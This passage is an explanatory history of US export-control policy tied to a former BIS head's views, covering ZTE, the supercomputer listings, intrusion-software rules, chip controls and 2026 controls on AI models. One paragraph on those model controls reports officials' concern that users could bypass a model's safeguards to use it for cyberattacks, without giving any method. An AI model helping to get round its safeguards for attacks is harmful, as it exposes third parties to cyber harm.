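ZTE would owe the suspended sum only if it broke its agreement with BIS. Even without that sum, it had to pay about 28 times the value of the goods it had shipped to Iran. It also accepted three years of probation under an independent monitor, according to the Justice Department.

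BIS then took ZTE off the Entity List and added its former chief executive, Shi Lirong. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that Shi had signed the paperwork for the shell companies. Listing Shi was in line with Hirschhorn's policy on individuals, although Hirschhorn had left by then. The sanction was milder than Wang's, since it cut Shi off from American goods but involved neither prison nor a fine.

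The settlement broke down over the treatment of individual employees. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE had told the government that it was disciplining staff involved in the violations. It had dismissed four senior employees, but it had also promised to reprimand 35 others or cut their bonuses. In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about this and had paid full bonuses to people who took part in the scheme.

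BIS responded by activating the seven-year denial order it had suspended under the settlement. The order barred American companies from supplying ZTE, and within weeks ZTE said its main operations had stopped. President Trump announced that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get the company back into business, and linked the matter to trade talks with China. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its leadership and accept BIS-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. BIS lifted the ban in July.

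Senator Chris Van Hollen later told the Senate Banking Committee that Trump had reversed the ban because Xi asked him to. That account omits the heavy new penalties, but Trump did intervene in an enforcement case while negotiating over trade. Hirschhorn objected to such bargaining on principle.

In *Export Control Reform Implementation*, Hirschhorn (2019) said that he had been "involved in the development" of the Commerce Department's case against ZTE and had known about the start of its investigation of Huawei, another Chinese telecommunications company. He thought it best to say nothing specific about either, but he defended BIS's agents and lawyers as professionals who did not bring cases for political reasons.

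The public record does not show which decisions on ZTE Hirschhorn made. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds parties to the Entity List by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. Wolf signed the temporary licence. Hirschhorn told FreightWaves that ZTE's size had not deterred the government from pursuing it. The company's size may still have influenced how quickly BIS let suppliers resume sales to it.

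### Chinese supercomputers

A year before the ZTE listing, the same committee had used the Entity List against Chinese supercomputing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), published on 18 February, named the National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The university had used American processors and circuit boards to build the supercomputers TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, the second of which was then the fastest in the world. The committee believed both were being used for "nuclear explosive activities".

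Exporters now needed a licence to send the four institutions any item under BIS's rules, and could not use the usual exceptions. BIS would review these applications case by case, but it applied a presumption of denial to exports to seven people and firms in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, which it listed in the same notice for supporting the Haqqani network, a terrorist organisation. Case-by-case review left room for harmless sales to the Chinese centres, but it did not help Intel, which supplied the processors for TianHe-2. Commerce had told Intel in August 2014 that it needed a licence for the next batch, and then refused to grant one.

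Critics argued that the restriction would cost American companies sales and push China to make its own processors. In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking using processors designed in China, and the university later upgraded TianHe-2 with its own accelerator chips. The critics were right that China could do without Intel, but Chinese engineers had been developing the Sunway processors for years before 2015, so the listing may have sped up that work rather than started it. The listing also applied only to the named institutions, and BIS did not list the supercomputing centre in Wuxi that housed TaihuLight until 2021.

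Wolf signed this notice too, and it does not mention Hirschhorn. It controlled ordinary commercial chips because of the computer they would go into, and BIS took a similar approach in part of the chip controls it introduced in 2022.

### Intrusion software

BIS had more trouble when it tried to control hacking tools. In 2013 the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control equipment and software connected with "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or change how its programs run. According to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, the targets included spyware that governments use for surveillance.

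The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence to export systems that create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and technology needed to develop such software, to every destination except Canada. It did not propose to control the intrusion software itself. BIS would look favourably on sales to most American subsidiaries abroad and to the governments of a few close allies. For many other sales it would consider human rights, and it would presume denial for products that included or supported "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker.

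Security researchers use many of the same tools as attackers. Companies hire testers to break into their networks to find weak points, and BIS acknowledged that the proposal covered products for this purpose. It also covered unpublished research on how to exploit a flaw. A researcher who wanted to prove a flaw to a foreign software maker by sending it working code might have to apply for a licence first, and attackers could exploit the flaw in the meantime. Under the deemed export rule, a company might need a licence even to share the code with a foreign colleague in the same office.

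The law firm Steptoe warned that the burden on companies could be prohibitive, and ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* described similar complaints from technology companies. Even Privacy International, which campaigns against government spyware, thought the text did not clearly protect research.

BIS had admitted that it did not know what effect the proposed rule would have, and had asked companies whether it would harm legitimate research. It received almost 300 comments and did not adopt the proposal. Part of the problem was in the Wassenaar text, so the government had to renegotiate it with the other members, who agreed in December 2017 to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyberattack response. In October 2021, BIS issued a narrower rule with a new licence exception for much of the trade it covered. The rule took effect in March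 2022.

Wolf signed the 2015 proposal, and Hirschhorn's view of it is not on record. In 2019 Hirschhorn told senators that "the Government does not always get it right on its own". He was praising industry's comments on Export Control Reform, but the remark applies at least as well to the 2015 proposal. The episode also shows a drawback of the multilateral controls he preferred. Once the allies had agreed on a flawed text, the United States needed their consent to correct it, which took four years.

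### The bureau's budget

Hirschhorn thought BIS had too little money for all this. He told FreightWaves that its budget was about $74 million a year when he arrived and about $112 million when he left. He said he had tried to "beg, borrow, and steal" the money from Congress and from better-funded parts of the Commerce Department. The budget rose by about half, which did not keep pace with the growth in licences, and it also had to cover enforcement and policy work.

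In July 2019 Hirschhorn told the Senate Banking Committee that the bureau was still "one deep", so if the engineer who reviewed machine tool applications broke a leg, a chemist could not take over for three weeks. He put the budget at around $114 million and said it should be at least $130 million. He had earlier told FreightWaves that BIS needed another $15 million or $20 million a year and that it had taken on thousands of requests for exceptions to the steel and aluminium tariffs.

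Congress has since raised BIS's funding well above his figure, to about $191 million a year from 2023 to 2025 and about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, roughly twice what the bureau had when he left. By then BIS was also enforcing the new chip controls and the broad controls on Russia that followed the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so the increase does not mean that its staff had caught up with their work.

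## Public arguments on emerging technology, chips and China since 2017

After leaving BIS, Hirschhorn did some export control work for private clients and became a non-resident senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. He helped shape the law that now governs Commerce's controls.

In 2018 Congress was writing a bill to strengthen the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The first version would have required the committee to draw up its own list of sensitive technologies, similar but not identical to the existing export control lists. Hirschhorn told the Senate Banking Committee in July 2019 that he "and others" had persuaded the sponsors not to let a body without export control expertise create a second list. Congress instead passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) alongside the investment bill. At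 the 2019 hearing, Senator Sherrod Brown thanked Hirschhorn for his work on both laws.

ECRA has no expiry date, so it ended the cycle of lapsed statutes and emergency renewals. Most of it wrote existing practice into law, including the changes made under Export Control Reform. The main new requirement was that the executive branch identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not yet on any list. Before adding one, officials must ask for public comment and consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether it would stop the technology from spreading. Hirschhorn told the senators he was "uncertain whether this exercise will yield significant results".

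### Too early or too late

Hirschhorn doubted that anyone could write a precise rule for an emerging technology until people were using it in fairly specific ways. If Commerce simply told exporters not to send advanced materials technology to China, for example, an exporter would not know what he was allowed to ship, and a jury would not know whether he had broken the law. In his prepared statement to the Senate Banking Committee, Hirschhorn quoted a Supreme Court opinion from the month before: "a vague law is no law at all". He wanted officials to follow new technologies closely and control particular military or intelligence uses once these became concrete.

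BIS had begun much more broadly, asking in November 2018 for comments on 14 categories of technology, including artificial intelligence, robotics and quantum information. It received more than 230 comments. The controls it issued in May 2019 covered only five items, among them post-quantum cryptography and underwater transducers designed to work as hydrophones. The Wassenaar countries had already agreed on all five. Hirschhorn suspected that later controls on emerging technologies would be similar.

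Hirschhorn thought the government may be too late to control foundational technologies. ECRA does not define the term, and he took it to mean technologies already widely available. His example was the older chips that China buys in bulk for consumer products. The United States could restrict them again, but its allies might not, and China would then buy them there.

The two arguments are in some tension, because if officials wait until military uses are concrete, other countries may already have the technology. Hirschhorn told officials what to look for, but he did not explain how they could tell whether they were acting in time.

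Senator Pat Toomey raised a case that tested the second argument. Lycoming, a Pennsylvania company, makes piston aircraft engines whose design is many decades old, and hundreds already fly in China. Officials had refused the company a licence to bid on a Chinese drone project that the customer said was for delivering packages. Hirschhorn replied that an international missile agreement covers drones and that American policy is to do nothing to help the Chinese military. He thought the system was "largely" right but could not say whether it was right about Lycoming. His reasoning about old technology suggests that the refusal achieved little, unless the Chinese company had no other source of suitable engines.

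He also urged BIS to show companies its draft rules, because government experts do not always know what is on sale abroad. During Export Control Reform, officials had asked companies whether a draft covered too much or too little. He conceded that officials heard much less about drafts that covered too little. Companies have little reason to volunteer their own products for control, so consultation is better at catching rules that are too broad than rules that leave gaps.

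### Buchanan's case for controlling hardware

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University researcher who testified beside Hirschhorn, had a more definite proposal for AI. Machine learning systems need data, algorithms and computing power. He thought export controls would do little about data, which companies already guard, or algorithms, which researchers usually publish online. Computing power comes from physical machines, which governments can control more easily. To show that it was also becoming more important, Buchanan cited an OpenAI study that found the computing power applied to leading systems grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018.

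Buchanan therefore favoured controls on hardware, probably including the equipment that makes specialised AI chips. This avoids much of Hirschhorn's timing problem, because officials can measure a chip's performance without first working out what someone will use AI for. Buchanan agreed with Hirschhorn that the controls would need allied support, since much of the engineering expertise was outside the United States.

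### Acting alone

Hirschhorn made his comparison with damming half the river at this hearing, and said he had heard it from someone else. He would use unilateral controls only in special circumstances. A company that cannot export a technology from the United States has a reason to develop it elsewhere, and investors have a reason to follow. He said this had happened with machine tools, commercial space equipment and thermal imaging. In the 1990s, clients had told him they were moving research abroad because of the controls. He thought the United States had narrowly avoided the same result with computers and encryption by relaxing its rules.

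His best evidence came from thermal imaging. In 2003 he gave a paper at a symposium sponsored by the US Army's night vision directorate, warning that production and leadership in sensors were about to move offshore. Foreign customers wanted American sensors, but export restrictions limited the supply, and foreign makers were filling the gap. France, Israel and China later built strong industries, and American officials now have little idea where those products end up.

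His prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation made afterwards. But it does not show how much of the foreign industry resulted from the controls, because these countries also had military reasons to make their own sensors.

Nova Daly, a former Treasury official who had run the government's foreign investment reviews, was the third witness. He called the evidence that tight controls had helped foreign competitors anecdotal. He was more willing to act alone, and supported doing so where the United States held a "choke point" or its allies refused to join in. He did not think foreign availability should automatically rule out a control. A choke point is an exception to Hirschhorn's comparison, because the buyer has no other supplier.

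Daly also identified a weakness in multilateral controls. Countries agree on which items to list, but each decides for itself which licences to grant, so a strict country can lose sales to a lenient one.

### Security, rivalry and trade

The committee's chairman, Mike Crapo, asked whether export controls should also counter Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan to lead in high-technology industries. Hirschhorn found the idea tempting but possibly self-defeating. Allies had long suspected that American controls were really meant to gain commercial advantage. Administrations of both parties had denied it, and he believed the denials were true. Openly adopting economic aims would make it harder for the United States to get allies' help with the military ones.

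Daly cited the Trump administration's position that "economic security is national security". He wanted controls to address the parts of the Chinese plan that raised security or foreign policy concerns, so in practice he and Hirschhorn might have agreed on many items. They differed more over what the government could bargain away. Daly would accept looser controls in return for agreements that benefited national and economic security more.

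Hirschhorn objected to bargaining over controls "along with sales of beef, chicken, soybeans, and the like", and thought bargaining over enforcement was even worse. He said he had successfully resisted temptations to put export controls into trade talks under Obama too. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether such bargaining could ever be right, he said it would take "an extraordinary case".

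He did accept controls for human rights reasons, which ECRA expressly allows. When Warren asked about adding Chinese agencies involved in the mass detention of Uyghurs to the Entity List, he said the law gave ample authority to do so. He added that refusing to sell basic equipment that was available elsewhere might be an appropriate statement but have little effect on the government concerned.

### Foreign students

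In *Foreign Students and Technology Transfer*, a 2020 CSIS paper, Hirschhorn asked whether the traditional American welcome for foreign students still made sense when China was systematically trying to acquire American technology.

The deemed export rule applies on campus as it does in a company, except to students who have a green card or protection as refugees. The regulations also exclude much of what students learn:

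- **Catalogue courses:** anything taught in a university's standard listed courses and the teaching laboratories that go with them, even if the technology is on the Commerce Control List.
- **Fundamental research:** science, engineering and mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish, provided no contract or commercial secrecy restricts them. This exclusion comes from a Reagan administration directive of 1985, which told agencies to classify research if they wanted to protect it.
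- **Published information:** journals, library books, open conferences and public websites, including work that an author has submitted for publication.

To illustrate how much is openly available, Hirschhorn described a case in which he had been an expert witness. An East German physicist, on bail in Boston on espionage charges, missed his daily call to a probation officer. An FBI agent was about to close the airport when the physicist's lawyer found him by having the MIT library page him.

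The paper called the figures on Chinese students abroad "sobering". It reported that about 40,000 were abroad in 2000 and only a handful later returned. For 2018 it gave 662,100 abroad, of whom 480,900, or 73 percent, returned. These figures cover every destination, not just the United States, and don't show what the students had studied. The paper also put the number of Chinese students abroad at about 1.6 million, including roughly 400,000 in the United States. The two totals are hard to reconcile unless the 662,100 counts only students who left in a single year. The 73 percent would then compare departures with returns rather than track the same students.

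His two examples of misconduct do not bear directly on the exclusions either, because existing law already covered both. A University of Tennessee professor had employed Chinese nationals on work with Munitions List technology despite explicit warnings, and prosecutors had accused a Harvard chemist of lying about Chinese funding.

Hirschhorn declined to offer a solution. He noted that even the defense secretary, Mark Esper, when asked, had not called for tighter limits on Chinese students, and that nobody can know in advance which students will stay. He proposed that the government and universities at least review whether to narrow the exclusion for catalogue courses, whether to strengthen visa checks, and whether the intelligence agencies could supply more information about applicants' backgrounds.

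The first proposal seems inconsistent with his Senate testimony that the problems really lay with graduate students on funded projects. Changing the rule on courses would largely leave those students unaffected. A wider restriction could also conflict with the First Amendment. The paper cited Reagan-era Justice Department opinions that the government may be unable to stop people from publishing even applied research.

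### The 2019 claim about advanced chips

Hirschhorn has made no known statement on AI safety, and no known public comment on export controls since the handbook's fourth edition in early 2022. His view of the later controls is therefore unknown, but what he said in 2019 can still be checked against them.

He told the Senate then that the cutting-edge chips China wanted for military purposes were under tight multilateral controls and that "China cannot obtain them legally". This was wrong for AI processors, because most Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's leading data-centre chips without a licence. The main exceptions were buyers on the Entity List, such as the supercomputing centres BIS had listed in 2015. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), officials did not tell Nvidia until August 2022 that it needed licences for two flagship AI chips, the A100 and H100.

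His claim was more accurate for specialised chips on the Wassenaar list, such as radiation-hardened ones. But the list had not been updated to cover commercial processors that were becoming useful for military AI, and Hirschhorn overlooked this gap when he reassured the senators.

### The chip controls from October 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration cut off China's access to high-end AI chips such as the A100, as Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* recounts. It also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips. Buchanan, who by then worked at the White House, had recommended something close to this.

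The United States was able to act before its allies partly because its rules also covered many chips made abroad with American technology. Hirschhorn had opposed this kind of extraterritorial control when he represented industry. Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking machines, introduced their own equipment controls in 2023. Their response shows that a unilateral control can be a first step towards a multilateral one. It does not refute Hirschhorn, who had doubted that allies would follow an American lead if the purpose was economic, because Washington gave military reasons for these controls.

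The precision he had asked for is fairer to exporters, but the rules also showed that it requires officials to keep revising the limits. Once Nvidia knew the exact limits, it could design chips for China that fell just within them. PC Gamer's *US gov fires a warning shot at Nvidia* quoted the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, as saying that if the company redesigned a chip to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day". BIS widened the rules in October 2023.

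People still disagree about whether the controls have worked. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS when it imposed them, defended them in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* but accepted that their effect would fade. His interviewer observed that Chinese AI companies were, by some measures, about level with American ones. Some critics say the controls encourage China to make its own chips, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* points out that Chinese policy already aimed at self-reliance. As with thermal imaging, the effect of the controls is hard to judge because nobody can observe what China would have built without them.

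Hirschhorn's warning about driving business elsewhere applied more clearly to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped sales of advanced chips to about 120 countries. *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), from the technology policy institute ITIF, argued that the caps would isolate American firms and give Chinese competitors an opening even in friendly countries such as Israel and India. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

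### Chip sales for a share of revenue

In 2025 the government did what Hirschhorn had warned against. It restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and in July it told Nvidia it would grant licences after all. The Hill reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had linked the reversal to a wider deal on rare earths. More than 20 former security officials and five Democratic senators asked the department to reconsider, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025).

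In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales to China. Peter Harrell, a former Biden White House official, called the deal legally dubious in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Former Biden White House official Peter Harrell* (2025). He argued that it gave Commerce a financial reason to approve licences. ECRA forbids the department to charge a fee for considering an application. Supporters of the sales wanted to keep China dependent on American chips, but Harrell pointed out that the levy made those chips more expensive relative to Huawei's.

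Hirschhorn had objected to giving up export controls in exchange for farm exports. With these sales, the government also took a direct share of the proceeds, which makes it harder to tell allies that the controls have no commercial purpose. But the sales are not yet evidence that allies have become less willing to cooperate.

In January 2026 the administration issued rules allowing sales of the more powerful H200. BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* listed the conditions, including that China could receive no more than half as many chips as American customers and could not use them for military purposes.

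### Controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

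Officials feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass method it had seen was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

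The letter relied partly on the emerging technology section of ECRA, which permits interim controls. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown considered two steps novel, treating a model itself as a controlled item and treating remote access as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Hirschhorn headed BIS when it gave the 2011 and 2014 opinions, though there is no sign that he was personally involved. Brian Egan, his co-author on the handbook, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

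The letter met Hirschhorn's demand for fair notice only in part. It named two products, so Anthropic knew exactly what it covered, but it gave no technical threshold that other developers could use to tell whether their own models might be next.

The process was also very different from the one he had praised. In 2019 he told Crapo that changes to the control lists essentially required the agreement of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy. Jeffrey Kessler, who now holds Hirschhorn's old post, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). A letter is much faster than a rule, which matters if a dangerous capability is already on sale, but it gives outsiders no chance to point out mistakes beforehand.

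The Commerce Department exempted some trusted American users of Mythos on 26 June. By then a customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

### Remote computing

A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips can still rent them in a data centre abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule on this practice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Exporters need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that they know will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms restrictions. Data centres already supplying such companies have 90 days to obtain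 a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. There is an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions. Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, BIS did not have to claim, as it had with Anthropic, that using a computer remotely is an export.

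The rule involved more consultation than the Anthropic letter but less than Hirschhorn recommended. BIS published it, but put it into effect on 19 November and gave the public 60 days to comment afterwards. Powers (2026) had noted ten days earlier, in *Mind the Gap*, that Commerce was engaging less with industry. Advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to rent or stockpile computing power, an objection that Hirschhorn's case for consultation did not address.

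The rule is unilateral, and BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on their own purchases. Hirschhorn had objected to giving up security controls for trade concessions, but his objection does not cover using the threat of trade penalties to enforce a security control. He also thought allies would cooperate more readily if they trusted American motives, whereas here the United States is relying on pressure.
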